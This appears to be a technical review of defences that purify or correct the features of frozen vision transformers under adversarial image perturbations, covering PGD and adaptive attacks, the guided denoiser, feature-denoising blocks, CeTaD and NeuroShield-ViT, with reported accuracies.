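# Feature purification and residual correction as defences for vision transformers under adversarial attack

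## Adversarial perturbations, vision transformers and modules for frozen models

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a model give a wrong output. For images, it is a faint pattern added to the pixels that causes the network to put the image in a different class. The best-known defence trains the whole network on attacked images. Feature purification leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a small module to turn its disturbed internal features back into those the clean image would have produced. This appeals to the many developers who now build vision systems on a large pretrained image encoder, which they do not retrain and often could not afford to.

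### From pixels to tokens

The encoder is usually a vision transformer (ViT), a design introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) describes a common case, in which a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear projection maps each patch to a vector of fixed length, called a token. The network puts a class token at the front, which belongs to no patch and whose final state summarises the image. It also adds a learned position vector to each token.

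The tokens z then pass through a stack of identical layers, each of which makes two updates:

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

LN rescales the numbers. MSA is self-attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights with softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the length of a key. Each token then receives a weighted average of all the values. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The "+ z" and "+ z′" are residual connections, so each layer adds to the tokens instead of replacing them. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, has 12 such layers, tokens of length 768 and 86 million weights.

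In this structure, a disturbance can spread from one patch to all the others through attention, and to later layers through the residual connections. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined the attention weights of a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns to reconstruct hidden patches from the visible ones. In their printed example, the model reconstructs a hidden patch of a clean image mainly from patches that resemble it. When an adversarial perturbation is added, the model gives high weights to distant and dissimilar patches. NeuroShield-ViT, a defence with its own section below, builds on measurements of how such damage spreads through the layers.

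### One encoder behind many tasks

A frozen backbone is a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed while developers train something added to it. CLIP, a family of encoders trained on pairs of images and texts, and DINOv2, a family trained on images alone, are widely used this way. To build a classifier, a developer trains a small "head" that reads the encoder's features. Other heads can use the same features to outline objects or estimate depth. Sharing an encoder saves a lot of training, but it also gives every application the same weakness. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, call the shared encoder a "single point of failure".

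Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, built an attack that uses no head or labels. It changes the pixels step by step to lower the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked and clean images, after subtracting the average feature of a set of training images. They compared it with attacks aimed at one head, using a small DINOv2 model and photographs from PascalVOC. All attacks had the same strength, a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

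| What the attack aims at | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Class token, no head | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens, no head | 0.1 | 11.6 |

An attack on the segmentation head leaves the classifier with 40.6% accuracy. The attack on the patch tokens ruins both tasks almost as thoroughly as the attack specialised for each. It also cuts mean average precision for image retrieval on easy queries from 82.1 to 0.6. A version aimed at the image encoder in PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, lowers the model's accuracy without running its language part. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a single perturbation of the vision backbone also affects captioning and depth estimation.

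The encoder is still robust to everyday image changes. In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, classification accuracy was 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression and 95.3% after brightness was doubled. The adversarial pattern is harmful because an optimiser searched for it. They concede that their pattern does not survive resizing or flipping, which limits its use outside the laboratory.

### Budgets, attack methods and attackers

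NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For small perturbations of an image, capability is measured by the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change allowed per pixel, written as a fraction of the 0 to 255 scale. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image that lies within distance ε of an original the model classifies correctly, but to which the model assigns a different class. Clean accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, so the figure means little unless both are reported.

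The standard way to look for such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let L be the model's loss, θ its weights and y the correct label. PGD repeats the step

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y)))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π pushes any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. PGD-100 takes 100 such steps. Against an undefended encoder far fewer suffice: Belousov and colleagues took a DINOv2 classifier from 94.89% to 0.00% with 50 steps at ε = 3/255.

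PGD can also miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes a model look better defended than it is. Croce and Hein traced one cause to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. To show this, they took a published model for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and divided all its class scores by a constant. This does not change the model's decisions, but PGD then found many more adversarial examples. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where an attack's gradients are uninformative although adversarial examples still exist.

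Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks without manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test for a new defence, so a good result is not enough to show that the defence is robust.

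What the attacker knows about the model matters as much as the attack method. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. A black-box attacker can still mount a transfer attack by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model and hoping that it also fools the target. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, made such attacks more successful by altering the surrogate's attention maps and tokens during the forward pass, with an average gain of up to 7.0% over the best earlier surrogate refinement method. However, Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer between different pretrained encoders was inconsistent and followed no clear pattern.

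An attacker targeting a public frozen backbone does not face this uncertainty, because the surrogate and the target are the same network. Light retraining gives little protection. When Pulfer and colleagues adapted DINOv2 with LoRA, which trains small additions to the attention layers, head-free perturbations computed on the public original still cut accuracy to 10.4%. When all the weights were retrained, accuracy under the same perturbations was 92.4%, though an attacker with access to the retrained weights could compute new ones.

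An adaptive attacker designs the attack for the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence has been completely specified and limited only by the threat model. The term "white-box" can be misleading here, because many tests give the attacker full access to the encoder and the head but compute the perturbation as if the added defence did not exist. Belousov and colleagues tested JPEG compression this way as a defence. It kept 52.69% accuracy against PGD but 2.75% against SIA, an attack that averages its gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the pattern survives later processing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose own papers had attempted adaptive tests. They concluded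 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be fitted to its defence.

### Distortion and correction

Write f for the frozen encoder, x for the clean image and δ for the perturbation. The feature distortion is the difference that the attack makes:

Δf = f(x+δ) − f(x)

Residual correction adds a vector that a module Φ computes from the disturbed features:

corrected feature = f(x+δ) + Φ(f(x+δ))

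Both formulas follow *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a defence for CLIP. On attacked inputs, Φ should approximate −Δf, so that the sum is close to f(x). On clean inputs there is no distortion, so Φ should return zero. The residual form makes the clean case easy to handle, since a module that outputs zero leaves the encoder's features unchanged. A network that produced the whole feature vector from scratch would first have to learn to copy it.

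A partial correction can restore the correct prediction if it undoes enough of the distortion. Suppose a feature has two coordinates, which are also the scores of two classes, and the model predicts the class with the higher score. The clean image belongs to the first class and has the feature (0.8, 0.3). The attack adds a distortion of (−0.4, +0.4), which moves the feature to (0.4, 0.7), so the model predicts the second class. A module that undoes 60% of the distortion adds (0.24, −0.24) and restores the correct prediction, with the feature at (0.64, 0.46). If it undoes only 30%, the feature reaches (0.52, 0.58), which is closer to the clean one but still misclassified. The attack shifted the first class's lead by 0.8, from 0.5 to −0.3, so a correction along the same line must undo more than 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of the distortion to restore the correct prediction.

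The direction of the correction also matters. A module that fully repairs the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged gives (0.8, 0.7). This is 0.400 from the clean feature, slightly farther than the 0.396 that remains after undoing 30% of the perturbation in both coordinates. Yet (0.8, 0.7) yields the right class and (0.52, 0.58) does not. Reducing distortion therefore does not guarantee a correct answer, and a plot of shrinking feature distances cannot replace a measurement of robust accuracy.

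In use, Φ has no access to the clean features f(x). It receives a single vector and must infer from it whether the image was attacked and how the attack changed the features. During training, f(x) is available because the developer can attack a clean image and keep both versions. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, train their module this way, pairing clean images with attacked copies and with copies that carry random noise. The module can then learn which regions of feature space clean images occupy and in which directions the training attacks tend to push them.

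Where those regularities give out, so does the correction. If training penalises the squared distance to the clean feature, the best possible module returns an average over all the training cases that lead to the feature z in front of it:

Φ*(z) = −E[Δf | f(x+δ) = z]

If z = (0.4, 0.7), as before, and half the training cases with this feature are attacked images of the first class while the other half are clean images of the second, the average correction is (0.2, −0.2) and the result is (0.6, 0.5). The attacked images are then classified correctly and the clean ones incorrectly. If attacked images make up only 30% of the cases, the result is (0.52, 0.58), and the attacked images are misclassified instead. No module that sees only this vector can classify both correctly. Real features have hundreds of coordinates, so an attacked image and a clean one are unlikely to share exactly the same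 features by accident, but an attacker can aim for a near match. The scheme of Pulfer and colleagues includes targeted attacks, which steer the features towards a chosen point. The mixture of clean and attacked images in training also partly determines how a module trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

### Where a module can sit

A module in front of the encoder works on pixels. It needs no access to the encoder's weights, and one module can serve several models. It need not be a trained network. Belousov and colleagues use dithering, a printing technique that rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With three levels and a slight blur, their DINOv2 classifier reached 90.83% on clean images and 79.55% under SIA. A learned module can also take the residual form. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*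 (2024) examines a convolutional front end with a skip connection, which carries the input past the learned part. Defending at the pixel level is difficult because the damage that matters arises later, inside the encoder, and a pattern that barely changes the pixels is hard to tell from fine detail.

A module placed between the encoder's layers can act on damaged tokens before later layers process them. NAP-Tuning does this with small two-layer networks that compute a correction for each token. Zhang and colleagues argue that later layers can refine earlier corrections. However, an unneeded change to a clean image's tokens also passes through every later layer. Such modules require access to the encoder's internals, and training them requires backpropagating through the frozen layers.

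The last place to attach a module is the encoder's output. FeaturePurifier, the module of Khan and Krawczyk, corrects the patch features that DINOv2 outputs and leaves the encoder unchanged. A module here is simple to add and takes little compute to train, because developers can compute the features once and store them. However, every layer has already processed the disturbed tokens, and the module cannot recover any image detail lost in the process. A module that corrects only a single summary vector helps a classifier that uses that vector but not a segmentation head that uses the patch tokens.

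### Two established alternatives, and a clash of terms

Adversarial training changes the whole model. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

For each training image, an attack such as PGD searches for the worst perturbation within the budget, and training then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. The method has held up better under later scrutiny than most rivals, but every training step includes a multi-step attack, and they found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. Belousov and colleagues judge the computation prohibitive for large-scale pretraining. They add that the language model in a system like PaliGemma depends on the encoder's existing features, so retraining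 the encoder would mean retraining everything. As a compromise, developers can add a module Φ and pursue the same objective by adjusting only its weights.

Pixel purification leaves the defended model unchanged and uses a generative model to clean the image. Dou and colleagues trace the method from Defense-GAN in 2018 to DiffPure in 2022, which uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images step by step. Added noise drowns out the adversarial pattern, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. Choosing the amount of noise is difficult, as tests by Belousov and colleagues show. At a low setting, clean accuracy was 95.54%, but accuracy under SIA was only 2.23%. A high setting raised accuracy under SIA to 79.42% but reduced clean accuracy to 80.60%, compared with 94.89% for the undefended model, presumably because the noise erased parts of the picture,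 which the diffusion model then had to invent.

The term "feature purification" has an older and different meaning in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020), where it refers to a change that adversarial training makes to a network's weights. In their theory, ordinary training leaves a small "dense mixture" in each neuron's weights, a component that correlates weakly with very many of the patterns that make up the data. It hardly affects clean images, but a small perturbation along its direction can add up to a large effect. Adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps most of what each neuron had learned. They prove this for two-layer networks on a particular kind of synthetic data and report matching measurements on deeper ones. They use "features" to mean weights, which purification changes during training. The modules described here instead correct the feature vectors that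 a frozen network computes for each image.

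## Earlier denoisers: the guided denoiser, feature-denoising blocks and plug-in defenders

Researchers were using a classifier's internal features to guide the repair of attacked images before the vision transformer existed. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to clean images for a fixed convolutional classifier, and won an international competition with it. In April 2018, two other researchers used a standard attack to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero. Later modules have much in common with this denoiser, including some of the ways it was tested.

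### A denoiser that learns from the classifier's features

The denoiser D is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse summary, enlarges it again, and carries fine detail across through side connections. It receives the attacked image x+δ and predicts the noise. Subtracting the prediction gives the repaired image:

x̂ = (x+δ) − D(x+δ)

This is residual correction at the pixel level. Liao and colleagues also tried a plain autoencoder, which reconstructs the whole image and has no side connections. It cut the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%, while the U-Net kept it at 75.3%.

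They first trained the U-Net in the usual way, to minimise the pixel distance ‖x̂ − x‖. For attacks computed on the protected classifier with a budget of 16/255, the U-Net reduced the average distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy on the same images fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-Net, yet accuracy with it reached 36.7%.

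The explanation is that a network adds up many small changes. Suppose one unit sums 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Random noise of size 0.01 per pixel mostly cancels out and shifts the sum by about 0.01. An attacker can change each pixel by the same amount but match the sign of its weight, which shifts the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as much. A denoiser that removes 60% of this pattern from every pixel leaves a shift of 0.4. That is still forty times the effect of the random noise, even though the remaining change per pixel is smaller than the noise. Later layers can add up small changes in the outputs of earlier layers in the same way.

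Liao and colleagues measured this growth on 30 attacked images, using the relative size of the disturbance at each layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

After pixel denoising, E_l started low and rose through the network. At the top layer it was close to the value for images that had not been denoised, and far above the value for images with random noise. This rise is called the error amplification effect.

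Their remedy was to change the loss and keep the network. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) minimises the distance between the classifier's responses to the repaired and the clean image:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes through them to the denoiser. For a small remaining pixel error e, the difference in features is roughly Je, where J is the matrix of how much each feature changes with each pixel. The pixel loss depends only on the size of e, whereas the feature loss is large if J enlarges e and almost zero if J shrinks it, so the denoiser learns mainly to remove the errors to which the classifier is sensitive.

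The layer l can be the last convolutional layer or the logits (the class scores before the final softmax). Neither version needs labels. A third version trains the denoiser directly on the classification loss, which requires labels.

Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on 30,000 ImageNet photographs, each attacked in seven ways with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The attacks took one to eight gradient steps on three ordinary classifiers, singly or together. The next table gives percentage accuracy on 10,000 other photographs. The protected classifier is Inception-v3, a convolutional network. The comparison model is a version of Inception-v3 trained on attacks from several networks, a method called ensemble adversarial training.

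| Defence | Clean | Attack on the classifier, 4/255 | Attack on the classifier, 16/255 | Attack on another model, 4/255 | Attack on another model, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Denoiser, last convolutional layer | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
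| Denoiser, logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Denoiser, class labels | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

Moving the loss from pixels to logits, with the same architecture and training images, raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2% in the hardest test setting. The repaired images were also noisier than the attacked ones. When Liao and colleagues plotted the predicted noise against the true noise, the logit-guided denoiser's predictions overshot and scattered widely. They concluded that this denoiser removes part of the attack and also adds a helpful perturbation of its own.

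The denoiser also worked with a classifier and image classes it had not been trained on. A denoiser trained with Inception-v3 and placed in front of a ResNet, another convolutional network, gave 71.7% accuracy on the white-box test set at 16/255, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained with that ResNet and 38.4% for no defence. Training on 750 ImageNet classes and testing on the other 250 gave 65.7%, compared with 15.3% undefended. In the 2017 competition, an entry of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, came first among 107 teams, with a normalised score of 0.953 over all submitted attacks, compared with 0.924 for the runner-up.

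### What happened when the attack included the denoiser

Liao and colleagues call the attacks on the classifier "white-box", but acknowledge in a footnote that others would call them oblivious, because the attacker computed them without the denoiser.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, removed that restriction. They treated the denoiser and the classifier as one long network and ran ordinary PGD through both. Accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255, the smaller of the two budgets in the original tests. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class succeeded every time. They needed no new technique, because the released denoiser is differentiable and involves no randomness. Pixel Deflection, a second defence from the same conference, swaps random pixels in a way that has no gradient, so they had to approximate one. Accuracy under that defence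 also fell to 0%.

The result is consistent with the accuracies in the table. Liao and colleagues had generated all their training attacks in advance, on classifiers without a denoiser, and D learned to undo patterns of that kind. Its training included no patterns designed to withstand D, which PGD through the whole system finds directly. They suggest in their closing discussion that another network could generate attacks while the denoiser trains, which would at least have made the set of training attacks less fixed.

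Athalye and Carlini consider resistance to oblivious attackers too weak a standard to be useful, since any serious attacker would take a possible defence into account. They add that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its parameters. In their experience, defences that fail white-box tests also tend to fail black-box ones.

A later black-box test is consistent with that experience. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, took the five best attacks from the 2017 competition and counted an image as correct only if the defence classified all five attacked copies correctly. The competition's winner, the guided denoiser, scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most effective attacks. The all-or-nothing rule is harsh, and the perturbation budget of 32/255 was twice the largest that the denoiser had trained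 on. But an adversarially trained ResNet-152, also trained only up to 16/255, scored 43.1% under the same conditions.

Despite these tests, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim that the guided denoiser makes the target model more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks.

### Denoising blocks inside the network

Xie and colleagues moved the denoising from the pixels to the features. They had noticed that in an ordinary convolutional network, the feature maps of a clean image activate mainly on the object, while those of an attacked copy activate across the background. In one of their examples, the attack causes the network to classify a digital clock as a space heater.

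Their denoising block can follow any layer. It computes a smoothed version y of the features x, passes y through a 1×1 convolution W, which mixes the channels at each position without looking at its neighbours, and adds the result to the input:

output = x + W·y

The best smoothing operation was non-local means, which replaces the feature at position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

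y_i = (1/C) Σ_j w(x_i, x_j) · x_j

Here w is larger for positions with similar features, and C normalises the sum. One version computes its weights with a softmax, which makes it nearly the same as transformer self-attention, except that it averages the features themselves instead of learned values. Xie and colleagues also tried simpler filters that take a mean, median or similarity-weighted mean over a 3×3 neighbourhood.

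"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" added four denoising blocks to a ResNet by default and trained the whole network on attacked images only. Each training step used a 30-step PGD attack at 16/255, computed through the current network, including the blocks. Training the ResNet-152 without blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

Under a 10-step white-box PGD attack on ImageNet, the network with denoising blocks kept 55.7% accuracy, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier result. The same ResNet-152 without the blocks, trained in the same way, reached 52.5%. The blocks therefore account for 3.2 points of the 27.8-point gain, and the rest comes from better adversarial training and a different backbone. Under 2,000 steps, accuracy was 42.6% with the blocks and 39.2% without them. All these attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to withstand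 than attacks that succeed with any wrong class.

Part of the small remaining gain could come from the network being larger. Xie and colleagues tested this with a "null" block that keeps the 1×1 convolution and residual connection but does no smoothing. The next table shows accuracy under the five competition attacks, scored by the all-or-nothing rule.

| Added to the adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Accuracy (%) |
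|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1 |
| Four null blocks | 44.1 |
| Four blocks with a local filter | 43.6 to 44.4 |
| Four non-local blocks, dot-product weights | 46.2 |
| Four non-local blocks, softmax weights | 46.4 |
| Non-local blocks after every residual block | 49.5 |

The dot-product version has the same number of parameters as the null block, so the 2.1-point difference between them comes from the smoothing. Local filters do no better than the null block here, but they beat it under white-box attacks.

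Xie and colleagues also tested the residual form by removing parts of the block. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. Under 10-step PGD it fell to 52.1%, slightly below the network with no blocks. Without the residual connection, training failed. Smoothing discards useful signal along with the noise, and the network apparently needs both the original and the smoothed features, with a learned weighting between them.

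With a frozen backbone, such blocks would have to work without joint adversarial training. Xie and colleagues trained several versions on clean images only and found clean accuracy within about 0.2 points of the plain network's 78.91%, but they did not report attacks on these versions. Every layer of a vision transformer already contains an operation close to the best of these blocks, yet an undefended DINOv2 classifier drops to 0% accuracy under a short PGD attack. This suggests that averaging over similar positions adds robustness only when the network is trained to use it that way.

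Adversarial training also lowered the plain ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 78.91% to 62.32%. The adversarially trained model with denoising blocks reached 65.30%. A developer who cannot retrain the backbone avoids this loss but also forgoes adversarial training, which produced most of the robustness.

Attackers had circumvented pixel denoisers such as the guided denoiser in white-box tests, whereas feature denoising still helped there. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that denoising features makes a network harder to fool. But the feature blocks were trained against attacks that passed through them and the guided denoiser was not, so training could also explain the difference. Separating the two explanations would require training a pixel denoiser against attacks on the full system, or putting feature blocks into a frozen network. NAP-Tuning comes closer to the second test because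 its backbone stays frozen.

One advantage of freezing the network is that the clean image's features stay fixed, so they can serve as both the target for the correction and the reference for measuring the noise that remains. Xie and colleagues could not compare the amount of feature noise across their models because adding a block and retraining changes the scale of all the features.

### A pretrained transformer as a plug-in defender

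The guided denoiser needed 210,000 attacked images, and joint adversarial training needed a large cluster of GPUs. *Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where an operator has neither the images nor the GPUs. An attack appears on a model already in service, and the operator must defend the model quickly, with only a few clean and attacked examples and without changing the model itself.

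Their method, CeTaD (Considering Pre-trained Transformers as Defenders), puts a pretrained transformer in front of the service model. The transformer keeps the weights it learned on other tasks, and only the parameters of its normalisation layers change. After rescaling a token's numbers, such a layer applies a learned gain γ and a learned shift β to each coordinate:

LN(z) = γ · (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

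A transformer the size of ViT-Base has two of these normalisation layers in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end, so the gains and shifts total 25 × 2 × 768 = 38,400 of its 86 million parameters. A handful of examples may be enough to adjust so few parameters, though they could not determine the weights of a whole denoiser. This approach assumes that a pretrained transformer already computes generally useful functions and that rescaling its internal signals can turn one of them into a defence.

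Wu and colleagues tested CeTaD's effectiveness and transferability with one-shot adversarial examples, the setting with the fewest attacked images, and varied its components and training data. They present it as suitable for various attacks and for any differentiable service model. Transfer between attacks matters more for CeTaD than it did for the guided denoiser. Liao and colleagues could train the guided denoiser on a mix of seven attack settings, and they still warned that its ability depends on how well the training set represents future attacks. CeTaD learns from a few examples of the attack already under way, so if the attacker changes method, the defender has to handle an attack it wasn't trained on.

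An attacker who learns of the defender and has both sets of weights can also do what Athalye and Carlini did, and compute a perturbation using gradients through the defender and the service model together. Tuning CeTaD requires the same gradients. Transfer from one attack on the service model to another is no evidence about this case, because neither attack is computed through the defender.

### The guided denoiser as a target today

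Researchers still test transfer attacks against the guided denoiser. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, lists it among five widely used defence pipelines. The denoiser won its competition in the same black-box setting.

It still looks strong against older transfer attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports success rates of 6.9% for DIM and 16.9% for TIM, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. These attacks compute gradients on resized or shifted versions of the image.

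Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, used the same surrogate with newer attacks and a budget of 16/255, which is within the denoiser's training range. At each of ten steps, their attack, FRO, makes 21 copies of the image, stretches and shrinks parts of each copy, tilts each copy as if seen from an angle, and averages the gradients over the copies. A perturbation that works on all these views depends less on the details of the surrogate. They compared FRO with five other recent attacks of this type, including SIA, against several defences.

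| Defence | Success rate of the six attacks, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | 79.3 to 92.3 |
| Ensemble adversarial training, three networks | 76.1 to 96.2 |
| NRP in front of a ResNet-18 | 74.9 to 81.7 |
| NRP in front of a ViT | 29.9 to 41.4 |
| DiffPure | 28.6 to 47.6 |
| PGD adversarial training | 37.8 to 43.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 to 36.0 |

NRP, the Neural Representation Purifier, is closely related to the guided denoiser and also learns to match the features of clean images. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and combines the answers. The networks behind these defences differ, so the ranking is only approximate. For example, much of the gap between the two NRP rows comes from the surrogate, because perturbations from a convolutional network transfer less well to a ViT even without a defence. FRO succeeds on 61.0% of images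 against an undefended ViT and 94.4% against an undefended ResNet-18.

FRO succeeded on 92.3% of images against the guided denoiser, compared with 87.6% to 96.4% against five undefended convolutional networks other than the surrogate. The denoiser therefore offered little or no visible protection, even though Liu and colleagues did not design FRO against it or give the attack access to its weights.

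## NeuroShield-ViT: finding and suppressing the neurons an attack uses

Liao and colleagues observed small pixel errors growing from layer to layer in a convolutional network. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) looked for the same growth in a vision transformer and used what they found to build a defence, NeuroShield-ViT. It identifies neurons that become important only when the image is under attack and suppresses them, without any training or additional network. The published accuracies are high, but their pattern suggests that the attacks targeted the undefended model.

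### Measuring the damage layer by layer

The measurements use ViT-Base, whose 12 layers Islam and colleagues number 0 to 11, and 500 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 100 classes. They paired each photograph with a randomly chosen target image and perturbed the photograph until its final class token nearly matched the target's. They call the attack IGO (iterative gradient-based optimisation). It comes from Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, and runs gradient descent on

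L = ½ ‖f(x+δ) − f(x_target)‖²

Like the head-free attack of Pulfer and colleagues, IGO needs no labels or classifier. Salman and colleagues also found that changing an image along the directions their attack finds moves its embedding about a hundred times as far as a change of the same size along random directions.

Islam and colleagues compare a clean feature a with its attacked version b using cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which ignores the vectors' lengths and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The class token hardly changes in layers 0 to 2 and drifts away gradually in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, its similarity to the clean version drops sharply while its similarity to the target's class token rises. The final similarity to the target is set by the attack's goal of 0.97, so the useful finding is that most of the visible change comes late.

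They also compared the patch tokens, which the attack does not target, at three points in every layer: the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the sum after the residual connection. The next table gives the percentage of patch tokens whose clean and attacked versions have a similarity above 0.8.

| Layer | Attention output | MLP output | Residual sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
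| 2 | 99.5 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 43.1 | 53.9 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 17.0 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 16.9 | 11.6 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The MLP output diverges first. The attention output diverges later but further, and at layer 11, 59% of its tokens have a similarity below 0.2. Islam and colleagues say that the residual sum stays closer to the clean image even in later layers, which is true at layers 8 and 9, but the MLP output is closer in the last two layers. The division into early, middle and late layers is somewhat arbitrary, because the MLP column falls by 6 to 14 points at every step from layer 0 to layer 8.

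The collapse of the patch tokens at layer 11, shown in the bottom row, cannot change the answer of a classifier that reads only the class token, because such a classifier doesn't use the patch tokens after the last attention step. It would, however, harm a segmentation head. The measurements also lack a comparison with random noise of the same size, which Liao and colleagues had included, so we cannot tell how much of the divergence is specific to the attack.

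### Neurons that matter only under attack

A neuron here is one coordinate of the output of a linear layer, either in attention or in the MLP. Islam and colleagues score neuron j in layer l by multiplying its activation a by its gradient g and adding up over the N patches:

I_j = Σ_i a_{i,j} · g_{i,j}

The product of a neuron's activation and its gradient estimates how much the neuron contributes. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and the gradient of a class score with respect to it is 0.3, setting the neuron to zero would lower the score by about 0.6. The paper does not specify whether it uses the gradient of a class score or of the loss.

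They then take the p% of neurons with the largest scores in absolute value, once for the clean image and once for the attacked one. The adversarial neurons are those in the attacked image's top set but not in the clean image's:

A = N_attacked \ N_clean

For example, each MLP hidden layer in ViT-Base has 3,072 neurons, so the top 1% contains about 31. If 20 of the attacked image's top 31 are also in the clean image's top 31, the other 11 are adversarial.

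Islam and colleagues plotted the share of adversarial neurons for p = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2%. The share is low in layers 0 to 2 at every p. It reaches 30 to 40% in layers 3 to 8 when p is at least 1%, and peaks at 60 to 70% in the later layers for p = 2%. The share rises earlier and further in the MLP than in attention. They do not say what these percentages are a share of. At most 2% of all neurons can enter the top set for any one patch, so the figures must be either the fraction of the top set that is new or a total pooled over many patches.

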